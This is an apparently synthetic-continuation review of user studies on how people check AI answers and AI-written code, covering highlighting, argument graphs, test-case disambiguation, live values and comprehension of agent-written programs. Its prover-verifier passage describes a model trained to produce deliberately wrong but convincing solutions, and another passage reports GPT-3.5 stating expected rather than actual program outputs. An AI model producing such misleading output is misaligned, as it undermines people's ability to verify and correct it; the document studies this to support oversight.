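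The students had also learned this maths years earlier and could have solved most of the problems themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether they could catch mistakes in familiar material, unlike the experiment with exam questions that readers couldn't solve. It didn't test whether anyone could use the method on a new problem. It also couldn't show whether people understood the model, because the mistakes came from an existing collection of planted errors.

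### Highlighting the facts that the model used

The colours in these formats were based on *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), which tested highlighting on its own. The model marks the key facts in a question and then the places in its answer that use them, and the reader sees both in matching colours. For comparison, the researchers removed the highlights from the same answers, so the wording was identical.

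They had 63 students each judge ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half the answers were wrong.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |

Highlights made people faster, but also much more likely to accept a wrong answer. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 51 points to 39. The researchers don't report significance tests. Judging by how much scores varied between people, the increase for wrong answers is probably real, but the increase for right answers could easily be due to chance.

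The time limit may explain part of both differences. People had two minutes per answer, and the researchers counted a timeout as a rejection. Readers without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often and got credit for rejecting wrong answers they hadn't finished checking.

One of the wrong answers that people accepted shows how highlights can mislead. A passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. Asked how many the kicker had made in the fourth quarter, the model answered two and highlighted only the first two. A reader who checked the highlighted phrases would have found them all accurate, but the model had missed the third field goal, which was not highlighted.

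Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy by about 3 points on common tests, because models are usually right. Their figures imply that highlights improve overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model is right 90% of the time, people with highlights would accept about 51 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones out of every 1,000. Highlights are then worth using only if accepting a wrong answer is less than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. This also assumes that the gain for right answers is real.

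People detected errors better with colours in one experiment and worse in the other. This may be because the school maths formats coloured every variable, while these highlights marked only what the model had selected as important. People who saw nine wrong solutions out of ten may also have learned to distrust every solution, coloured or not.

### The same argument as text and as a graph

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled comparison of text and graphs. GPT-5.4 first laid out the reasoning for an answer as an argument map, in which arrows show which statements support or count against others. The researchers then turned each map into either a graph or text with headings and bullet points. The graph's short phrases expanded into full sentences, so both versions held the same information.

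The 204 participants answered 15 questions, saw the reasoning after each one and could then change their answer. For five of the questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer. Some people had verbal puzzles, such as using a list of someone's movements to work out when they could have visited a park. Others had visual puzzles in which they completed a grid of shapes.

On the verbal puzzles, people shown graphs followed wrong answers 14 points less often than people shown text, and replaced a wrong answer with the right one 13 points more often. On hard questions, the differences were 20 and 18 points. There was no benefit on easy questions, but only one of them had wrong reasoning, so this is weak evidence that graphs don't help there. The benefit seemed to come mainly from people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

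On the visual puzzles, people rejected right answers 19 points more often with graphs than with text, and replaced wrong answers with right ones 23 points less often. They also spent less time on each question, 28 seconds instead of 37. Wang and colleagues suggest that graphs suited the verbal puzzles because each arrow stood for a logical step that people could check. On the visual puzzles, people had to match phrases about shapes to the picture, and many asked for marks on the picture itself.

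For both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format that helped them less, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the wrong one. They found graphs less satisfying and more demanding than text on the verbal puzzles, but more satisfying and more helpful on the visual puzzles.

This is better evidence for graphs than the school maths experiment, because the text had the same content and a clear layout. But the graph also had colours and expandable boxes, which the text lacked, so the arrows may not explain all of the benefit.

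### Longer reasoning

The school maths solutions had only four to seven steps, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) divided such text into phases and displayed it as nested boxes or a timeline, with summaries that opened to show the original wording. In a study with 18 people, both displays helped participants describe the model's stated reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, than the raw text did. Participants understood the text better, but it may not describe what the model actually computed.

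The researchers had also designed a graph with boxes and arrows but dropped it after four experts tried it. In long reasoning, the arrows crossed and people had to search for the next step, while the other two displays had an obvious reading order. A graph may therefore work for a short problem like the bathroom floor but be a poor choice for reasoning a hundred times longer.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that shows reasoning text as a graph and flags possible errors. Its user evaluation consisted of interviews with 16 people, which can show whether they like the tool but not whether it helps them catch more errors.

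### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, rather than changing how the solutions are displayed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at OpenAI, found that training a model only to get school maths answers right made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The researchers then trained the model together with a much smaller one that rated whether its solutions were correct. The large model alternated between writing correct solutions that the small one would rate as correct and wrong solutions that it would also rate as correct. By the end, people could judge the solutions meant to be correct about as well as they could before any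 of this training, in a main test with 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgements. People's accuracy on the deliberately wrong solutions fell as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the solutions in order of training over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

When trained to write the easier solutions, the model got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% when trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They call a rewritten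 solution faithful if it reaches the same answer as the original, so a solution could be faithful in this sense and easy to check but still misdescribe how the first model solved the problem.

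## Checking generated code through paraphrases, test cases and live values

The students who checked school maths solutions could step through the pseudo-code but couldn't run it with other numbers. People can run a real program, so they can find out what it does without relying on a model's description. They still have to decide whether it does what they wanted, because a program can run without errors and compute something other than what its user intended.

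### What a description leaves open

In *How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language*, Pickering, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured how well people put small data tasks into words. They paired 242 online workers. In each pair, the sender read a long-winded description of a task, such as counting the even numbers in a list, and rewrote it in simpler terms. The receiver saw only the rewritten version. Both then had to work out the correct output for the same four inputs.

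Senders got 66% of the outputs right and receivers 52%. The researchers also gave the senders' descriptions to GPT-4, which got 60% right when it worked out the outputs directly and 46% when it wrote a Python program to do so. They describe GPT-4 as only slightly better than the human receivers, but they compare it with 58.9%, which is the average for senders and receivers together.

The researchers examined 100 of the descriptions and found that 45 contained everything needed to work out the outputs, while 33 contained none of it. One sender asked whether "Small" and "Big" could make an amount exactly equal to "Goal", without explaining that Small was the number of $1 bills and Big the number of $5 bills. The programs GPT-4 wrote from complete descriptions got an average of 3.47 of the four outputs right, compared with 1.27 for programs written from descriptions with none of the necessary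 information.

The problem was partly poor wording, but many senders also hadn't understood the task they were describing, since they got a third of the outputs wrong themselves. People with a task of their own know roughly what they want, but they may not think about unusual inputs. The senders left out all information about those in 43 of the 100 descriptions.

In ordinary conversation, people fill such gaps by asking questions. About half of the pairs could do this, and one receiver asked whether "even" referred to the numbers or to how many times each appeared. But on average, receivers who could ask questions did no better than those who couldn't.

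In a second experiment, 95 people described five harder tasks directly to GPT-4. Only 22 of 100 sampled descriptions were complete. When people had to add examples of inputs and outputs, GPT-4's programs got an average of about 0.4 more outputs right out of four. Letting GPT-4 ask once for clarification made no measurable difference to its programs, and some of its questions were unhelpful, such as whether a client had to pay for a free smoothie. Even with complete descriptions, its programs averaged only 0.7 correct outputs. A current model would presumably do better with complete descriptions, but it would still have to guess any rule the person left out.

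Examples seem useful, but people are not very good at writing them. Half of the non-programmers' descriptions in the second experiment contained at least one wrong example. People may find it easier to react to something concrete that a computer has produced from the code.

### Turning code back into a request

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built an Excel add-in that sent a user's request to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The add-in ran the resulting Python program and translated it back into plain-language steps. Users never saw the code, but they could edit the steps and send them back as a new request. The researchers call this grounded abstraction matching because it uses a request the user has just made to show how detailed requests have to be.

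In their example, a spreadsheet lists astronauts, the hours each has spent in space, and each astronaut's missions, separated by commas. The user types "calculate average mission length". The add-in fills in a new column and shows how it calculated the values:

> column "Space Flight (hr)" divided by count "STS" from column "Missions"

STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle missions, so the program counts only those. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz. His average should be 1,653.5 hours per mission, but the program divides by one and gets 3,307. That result doesn't look obviously wrong, but the mistake is easy to see in the step itself. The user changes the step to count the commas and add one, then runs it again.

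Fixed rules produced these steps from the code, so the steps described the program that had actually run. This is safer than having a model describe its own work. Codex could still misread the steps when given them as a request, but in about 85% of cases the new program gave the same output as the old one.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues had 12 people use the add-in and another 12 use a version with general advice on writing requests, such as breaking a task into steps and stating the expected kind of output. Everyone completed all three tasks. The paraphrases did not significantly change the time people took, the number of requests they made, their workload or their ratings of the system. On the last task, checking houses against three criteria, people with paraphrases averaged 4.5 requests and the others 2.4.

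The two groups did revise their requests differently. People with paraphrases more often recognized a partly correct result and went on to the next step (19 times, compared with 7). One person who had asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won saw immediately that the program had used the host city column instead of the winner column. Liu and colleagues report a very large overall difference (χ² = 70.3), but their published totals give only about 29. That would still be significant if the 702 changes were independent, but they came from only 24 people.

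Participants said they had learned wording that worked, which would be a modest gain in understanding the model. Nobody tested whether they could predict which requests would succeed, or whether they wrote better requests once they no longer had the paraphrases. Because everyone finished every task, the study couldn't show whether paraphrases help people catch wrong results.

### Correcting a program through its explanation

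Yan, LaToza and Yao came closer to testing that in *INTELLIEXPLAIN* (2024). They gave students with little or no programming experience ten tasks in Python and ten in SQL, a language for querying databases. They chose tasks where GPT-3.5's first program was wrong. Ten students worked with GPT-3.5 in an ordinary chat. In a later study, another ten used IntelliExplain, in which GPT-3.5 explained its program, the student pointed out what was wrong, and GPT-3.5 revised the program.

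For SQL, the explanation was a question that the program would answer. One task was to count the different left-handed winners who took part in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. GPT-3.5's restated question included only winners whose opponents were not left-handed. Someone who can't read SQL can compare the two questions and see that GPT-3.5 added a condition.

Students solved 21.9% of the SQL tasks with IntelliExplain and 10.3% with ordinary chat. For Python, they solved 51.8% and 26.4%. The improvement for Python is large, but the explanations may not account for all of it, because only the IntelliExplain group saw the results of running the programs. The reported p-values (0.042 for SQL and 0.021 for Python) also appear to come from one-sided tests. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.08 and 0.04, so the improvement for SQL is uncertain.

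Every first program was wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether the explanations would also lead people to change programs that were already right. All 20 initial explanations described the code accurately, but only five of the ten for SQL and seven of the ten for Python included enough detail to reveal the mistake.

In about a third of conversations, students using ordinary chat checked the code in a riskier way, by asking GPT-3.5 to go through what the program would do with a particular input. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the expected result instead of the one the program would actually produce, and students who believed it accepted a faulty program. Running the program would have shown them the real output.

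*Dango* (2025) describes a data-cleaning tool that also lets users edit a plain-language explanation of the code. The tool asks clarifying questions too, so users don't have to find every misunderstanding by reading.

### Test cases on which programs disagree

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that finds misunderstandings by asking the user about test cases. A model writes several programs for the same request and several tests, each with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the user a test that some programs pass and others fail. The user says whether the proposed output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that don't fit the answer.

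It chooses the test that divides the programs most evenly:

Score of a test = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and the programs that fail it. If five programs pass and five fail, the score is 1, and either answer from the user removes half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 0.11. If all ten pass, the score is 0, because the user's answer can't help choose between them.

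Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. A model might write either of these programs, where `a` and `b` are the lists:

```
Program 1:  [x for x in a if x in b]
Program 2:  sorted(set(a) & set(b))
```

Program 1 goes through the first list and keeps every item that is also in the second. Program 2 removes duplicates before it compares the lists.

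| Lists | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] | [2, 2] | [2] |

Most people would think of an example like the first pair of lists, but both programs return the same output for it. For the second pair, TiCoder might propose [2, 2] as the output. If the user says no, TiCoder discards Program 1, because duplicates shouldn't count. The user doesn't have to read any code or realize beforehand that the request was ambiguous.

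Even if the user had said yes, Program 1 could still have been wrong. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 3], it would return [2, 2], but a user who wanted to match items one for one would expect [2]. TiCoder would show the user this case only if the model had also written a program that matched items one for one. If every program contains the same misunderstanding, they all give the same output and no test can distinguish them.

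### Fifteen programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. Lahiri, a co-developer of TiCoder, later described them all as professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Each task came with five programs, only one of them correct, and the person had to say which one, if any, was right. They could run the programs.

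| | No test questions | Say whether an output is right | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Seconds per task | 328 | 284 | 254 |

People judged correctly about twice as often when they only had to say whether a proposed output was right. When they had to supply the output themselves, the improvement was not significant. Both versions reduced the workload people reported, and neither significantly affected time. The percentages are presumably adjusted estimates, since 84% of 15 people is not a whole number.

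Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to check, since two correct answers about tests left people with only three or four to choose from. That would raise a random guesser's score from 20% to at most 33%, so it can't explain the whole difference. People could also use the tests as a starting point for their own checks. Without the tests, some people wrote ones that missed the error or tried only the programs that looked right.

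Supplying an output can be harder than judging one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who was shown the correct output, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. A mistake like this makes TiCoder discard the correct program. The researchers warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it, although on another task everyone rejected the wrong outputs they saw.

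Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who always answers correctly. On one standard set of programming problems, one answer raised the share GPT-4 Turbo solved from 63% to 78%, and five answers raised it to 81%. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. The average improvement of about 46 percentage points in the paper's abstract doesn't match the published results, which average about 33 points even with the more demanding kind of answer.

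### From examples to general rules

A test covers only one input. Lahiri argues that models should also help people state rules that apply to every input, and calls the general goal intent formalization, which means turning an informal request into something a computer can check. For example, someone who asks a model to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want [1, 2, 3, 4] or might want [1, 3, 4], with the repeated number gone entirely. A test can record the right output for this list, while a rule that the result must contain exactly the numbers that appeared once would determine which numbers to keep from any list. The program can check that rule each time it runs.

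Some evidence suggests that models can write useful rules. In one collection of real bugs in large Java projects, rules written by models caught one bug in eight. But the rules need checking too. GPT-4's specification for the shared-elements problem required every item in the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic check found the gap by changing correct outputs to wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them.

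Lahiri accepts that only the user can decide whether a rule is right, and that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions. The study of 15 programmers is also weak support for this part of the argument, because they judged single outputs rather than general rules. Most people can say whether they want [2, 2] or [2], but they may not notice that a general rule allows an empty list, and the experts evidently didn't. Rules of this kind can even be formal statements that a computer proves for all inputs, and then it matters even more whether they match what the user meant.

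### Showing a program's values as it runs

Tests show a program's inputs and outputs, but someone choosing or repairing a program may need to see what happens in between. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built Leap, a Python editor that shows the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them as the user edits. Seventeen people, mostly students, used it to check five suggested programs for each task. Eight had live values, and the other nine could run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

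In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a piece of text and break ties alphabetically. None of the five programs did this correctly. The text people received had two tied pairs, and live values showed their equal counts. Five of the eight people with live values found the problem this way, while only one person without live values found it from values inside the program.

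Three people without live values showed overreliance by accepting a wrong program. One never ran the code, and the other two tried only one program and missed the tie. One of these two had relied partly on a comment in the code, a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. The comment was wrong that the program settled ties alphabetically, so it was an ordinary misleading explanation even though it was inside the program.

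The other task involved calculations on a table of dogs, and two of the five programs were right. Three people without live values ran out of time before they had finished checking. They were slow because they had to add print commands, run each program again and remember which ones looked promising. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this under-reliance, but these people hadn't rejected a correct program.

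All six failures occurred without live values, but the difference was not significant for either task (p = 0.206 for both). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. That comparison would give a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers didn't make it, and choosing it after seeing the results makes it less convincing. Leap probably helps, but measuring how much would take a larger experiment.

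The results fit the maze experiments, where people relied less on wrong answers when checking took little effort. On the dog task, people with live values spent 14% of their time in the panel of suggested programs, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. On the letter task, their workload was no lower. More of them had found the error and were trying to fix it, and the live values didn't show them how.

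Whether live values expose a bug also depends on the input. If the text hadn't contained a tie, every value would have looked right. TiCoder's method of choosing inputs on which programs disagree would be a good way to choose inputs for Leap, but neither study combined the two.

### Checking an analysis of data

Data analysts often have no known answer to test against, because they are doing the analysis to find it. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed analysts checking AI-generated analyses. They often quickly checked the data to see whether the results were plausible. The analysts also needed to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts to tell whether the AI had grouped the data correctly.

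Interviews with 18 people who make data visualizations, reported in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), suggest that such quick checks are still common. Eight looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points, and five checked figures such as the minimum and maximum. Four ran the code and two read through it. Two asked the model for different charts of the same data, and one asked it for explanations. These counts cover only the methods people happened to mention, but the interviewees mostly compared results with data and seldom read the code or asked the model for explanations.

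Quick checks can miss errors in how an analysis treats the data. Suppose a charity's records show donations of $10 and $20 and one blank. The average is $15 if the program ignores the blank and $10 if it counts the blank as zero. Both look plausible, and the right one depends on what the blank means. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models given the same request and data could reach different conclusions, partly because their programs handled missing values differently and so included different records.

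*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends running the same analysis many times. Comparing the results would work much like TiCoder, since a disagreement shows where the request left a choice open. Someone who knows the charity could then say what a blank means. But the models in this study wrote each program in one attempt, and a model that can inspect and correct its work might vary less.

People who don't program have more trouble. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales staff read plain-language explanations of marketing data analyses. The researchers repeatedly warned them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for some, but the staff couldn't reliably find the mistakes. Dividing the explanations into clear steps and listing alternatives for each decision helped, though people often struggled to reason through them. The novices who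 used IntelliExplain did better than those with ordinary chat, but they could also see what the programs returned. For people who can't read code, a plain-language explanation is probably a poor substitute for seeing results on data they know.

### When the model runs its own tests

The user studies of Liu's add-in, IntelliExplain, TiCoder and Leap all date from 2023 or 2024 and gave participants short, separate tasks. Newer tools such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's coding agent can plan a whole feature, write the code, run tests and fix what fails, often without supervision. They can find many of the errors that people using Leap had to find themselves, such as crashes. Lahiri points out that many people now accept the resulting code with little or no review.

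An agent's own tests are less useful for finding a misunderstanding. If a model assumes that duplicates count as shared elements, it will probably write a test that expects [2, 2], and its program will pass. The test exposes the mistake only if someone who knows what the user wants reads it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit start from written requirements, which makes it easier to trace what the code is for. But the requirements are in ordinary language, and "return the shared elements" is as ambiguous there as in a chat.

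Showing the user a few tests would therefore be worthwhile even if the model never made a programming error. People can approve a test without understanding the code, and the approved tests can later reveal when a change has broken something. This method is harder to use on large programs. TiCoder finds ambiguities by generating many versions of a short function, which would take a lot of computation for a large program, and an agent building a whole feature may make hundreds of choices that the request left open. Lahiri suggests ranking the possible questions by how many bugs the answers would prevent, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this for large programs.

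## How well people understand code that a model wrote for them

Approved tests may be enough to check a program, but anyone who later has to repair it, extend it or explain it to a colleague needs to know how it works. People may take in very little of the code, even though it seems a good artefact to share for this purpose because all of it is on the screen and it states exactly what the computer will do.

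### Beginners working out what code does

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students whose only programming course had been an introduction to Python. Each student did five tasks. In each task, the student read a description of a small function and wrote down what it should return for three given inputs. The student then saw a function that Code Llama, an older open model from Meta, had written for the same problem, and had to work out what that function would actually return. Half of the functions had bugs, and the researchers told the students to expect some.

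Students got all three outputs right from the description in 95 of the 160 tasks (59%), but from the code in only 52 (32.5%). They failed on the code in 55 of the 95 tasks where they had understood the description.

In one problem, the function had to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. One of Code Llama's versions did this:

```
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
words.sort()
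words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
```

The function's first line reverses each word, the second sorts the words, and the third reverses each word again. Given "dog" and "cab", it should return "bac" and "god" but returns "cab" and "dog". A student who assumes the code works will write "bac" and "god" without noticing the third line. Of the 32 students, 29 made this kind of mistake at least once, giving the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code was right.

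Most students also encountered Python they hadn't learned. Eighteen mentioned unfamiliar syntax, such as the `[::-1]` that reverses a word, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar built-in functions. Seven had trouble with basic ideas. One concluded that a function that called itself, a standard technique called recursion, would always cause an error. Comments in the code made no detectable difference, and the students who complained about them were split between wanting more and wanting fewer.

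The 32.5% figure probably overstates how well students understood the code. When a function was correct, a student could get full marks by repeating the answers from the description, and students did significantly better on correct functions. But Zi and colleagues didn't compare the results with code written by people, so the difficulty may come from compact Python in general. A current model could avoid much of it if asked for code that a beginner can read.

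### Whether an explanation of the code helps

The obvious remedy is to have the model explain its code. *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of a code editor tool that used GPT-3.5 to explain whatever code a person highlighted. Thirty-two people changed one unfamiliar program with this tool and another with a web search engine. They completed significantly more of the requested changes with the tool, but they weren't significantly faster and didn't score significantly higher on a quiz about the code. Each quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. But a person can also change the right line of a program without understanding much of the rest, so completing more changes doesn't necessarily show better understanding.

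*Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (Bernstein, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, with 971 first-year engineering students learning C. Each student saw two short programs, with three explanations of each from GPT-4o. For the generic version, the researchers sent the model the same prompt three times, asking it to explain the code. For the varied version, they asked for one explanation of what the function does, one of the concept behind it and one of the program's goal. Students then answered a multiple-choice question and an open question, such as how the recursive program compares with one that uses a loop.

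| Open question about a program that | Right with varied explanations | Right with generic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up a list of numbers | 47.9% | 40.2% |
| Randomizes a piece of text | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Counts a character | 70.1% | 62.4% |

Multiple-choice scores were above 87% in every group, which left little room for improvement. On the open questions, scores were about 8 percentage points higher with varied explanations than with generic ones in each of three comparisons. Bernstein and colleagues report this as not significant, because the p-value is 0.095 after correction for the three comparisons (it would be about 0.03 without). The correction seems too strict for three results that agree so closely. When the results are pooled, 58% of answers were right with varied explanations and 50% with generic ones. A rough calculation suggests that this difference is unlikely to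 be chance, even allowing for students who answered twice.

Varied explanations probably help a little. But every student saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either version is better than reading the code alone. The students rated the two versions as about equally helpful.

### Building a game with an agent or a chatbot

People might understand code better if they helped write it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variation of tic-tac-toe. In this version, each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and wins by filling a row or column.

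Half of the students worked with a coding agent that edited their files directly. It showed them each edit, which they could accept or reject, and summarized what it had done. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their files and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. None of the students knew they would be asked questions about the code afterward.

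Those questions had to differ from student to student, since no two had the same program. GPT-5.2 filled in templates and made up wrong options using each student's own code, for 12 questions of four kinds:

- which functions and page elements, from a list that included invented ones, were in the student's program
- which of two snippets that do the same thing was the student's own
- what a part of the program was for
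- what would happen if that part changed.

For example, the game's page has an element that shows whose turn it is, and the program finds that element by name. If someone renames the element but not the reference to it, the display stops updating. Students answered without seeing their code, except for the snippets in the questions.

| Kind of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the program | 70.1% | 79.3% |
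| Recognizing their own snippet | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Purpose of a part | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Effect of a change | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time, but did worse on every kind of question except the last. When asked to recognize their own snippets, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They could barely tell code they had just submitted from code they had never seen, even though they'd had a chance to inspect every edit and read a summary of it.

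Balepur and colleagues conclude that agents harm understanding, but the largest difference in the table is in what students remembered. Someone who has typed a loop will recognize it later, whether or not they understand it. The agent's programs were also longer, averaging 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83, so the students who used it had more to remember. The two groups did equally well on questions about the effect of a change, which come closest to testing what a person must know to modify a program.

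The questions about purpose are better evidence. Students had the snippet in front of them, so memory mattered less, and those who had used the agent still scored 23 points lower. The quality of a student's game hardly predicted their score, and the difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for it. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that students with the chatbot got easier questions because their games were often unfinished.

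### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features: a win for occupying all four corners, colours for the symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had the chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, scoring an estimated 3.8 points higher, with a confidence interval from −16 to 24. They should have struggled if the agent had left them with a poor grasp of their programs.

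Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Students who had used the agent started from better games, and it's easier to add a new way of winning to a game that already detects wins. But they also understood their games less well. A statistical model divides the difference between the groups accordingly:

Total difference = effect of a better starting game + effect of weaker comprehension + remainder

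3.8 = 17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5

Both effects are significant, but the remainder is not. These figures suggest that students who had used the agent would have done about 14 points worse if the two groups had started from equally good games. The researchers' own comparison also reverses when they adjust for success on the first task.

The adjustment is less convincing than the experiment it builds on. The researchers randomly assigned students to the agent or the chatbot, but they couldn't randomize how good the games were or how well students understood the code. A student who finished the game with only a chatbot was probably a capable programmer, while almost anyone could finish it with the agent. Comparing students with equally good games therefore compares ordinary students who had the agent with some of the best who had the chatbot. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for scores on a 12-question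 web programming test, which can't capture every difference in ability. Students who had used the chatbot had also practised with it on the first task, whereas the others had a five-minute warm-up.

The unadjusted result does not depend on these assumptions. On a program this small, students who let an agent write the first version extended it about as well as students who had written their own, though the interval is wide enough to allow for a substantial difference in either direction.

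In this experiment, unlike in many earlier ones, students' ratings of how well they understood their code were a fair guide to how well they scored. The students who had worked with the chatbot still preferred the agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7.

### Finding errors planted in one's own code

Programmers have begun to call this shortfall cognitive debt, meaning the gap between how well a person or team understands some software and how well they need to for the work ahead. As with a loan, they gain something now, in this case time, but may have to spend extra time later, when the code needs fixing. Other writers use the term for a decline in people's thinking skills, which is a different and much broader claim.

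Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tried to measure how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood code produced with a model's help. Each person wrote one short Java program alone and produced another with the help of Qwen3-32B, an open model, in a chat window. For a third task, they only read the description. Both programs had to pass a set of tests. The researchers then planted four errors in each person's two programs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and five in a ready-made program for the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

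| | Own code | Code from the chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of these finds that came from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

Oertel and colleagues summarize this in relative terms, saying that people found 11% more errors in their own code than in code from the chat, and did so 20% faster. In absolute terms, people missed about a third of an error more per program when the code came from the chat, and searched for 30 seconds longer. The chat had saved them ten minutes of programming, far more than the extra search time, but an undetected error could waste far more time than the chat saved.

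When the researchers combined both measures into the time taken per error found, the difference between people's own code and code from the chat was only just significant (p = 0.043). The difference between code from the chat and unseen code was much larger, so people seem to learn something about a program by requesting it, testing it and fitting it into place. Part of that difference may come simply from having worked on the problem.

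People found errors in their own code partly because they remembered what had been there before, and they were searching in the same session they wrote it. After six months, they might remember little of either program, so having written the code could help them less.

Participants also used the chat in different ways, which the averages don't show. Those who kept more of the model's lines in their solution, and those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Participants ran about as many checks on generated code as on code they wrote themselves, so they didn't use the time they had saved to test more. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

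### Experienced developers on a large program

A short piece of Java is an easy test of understanding, because anyone with some training can read all of it. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten professional developers working on a golf application with about 67,000 lines of code that none of them had seen before. The developers used GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for up to two and a quarter hours to add a series of features. The researchers counted how many of 136 automated tests each person's work passed. They also asked the developers to explain what they had done and how it worked. They scored the explanations of the first two tasks by checking them against the code each person had submitted, with a maximum score of 14.

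Qiao and colleagues split the developers at the middle of two scales, one for tests passed and one for understanding. Eight developers were in the same half on both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 for understanding, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but explained the work well and scored 10 for understanding.

These two cases show that it can happen, but not how often. The split also makes the rest of the group look more divided than it was. The four developers in the lower half on both measures averaged 8.5 for understanding, compared with 10.8 for the four in the upper half on both.

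The four developers who did well on both measures had source code open for only 1.5% of the session, so reading the code doesn't explain why they understood it. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work, and they checked the running application more than the others did. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time running tests themselves. The study had only ten participants, so these patterns are hypotheses to test in a larger experiment.

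Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning that people could reuse elsewhere. According to Oertel and colleagues, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Scores were especially low among people who had the AI write the code. The quiz covered the library, so this is a different loss from not knowing one's own program.

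Other studies found no such loss. Oertel and colleagues mention one with 21 people in which comprehension was about the same with and without AI. In another, with 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved performance on an existing program but not comprehension of it. Studies this small would detect only large differences. Oertel and colleagues tested each of 35 people under every condition and only just detected the difference they reported. The smaller studies are therefore evidence against a large loss of comprehension, but very little evidence against a moderate one.

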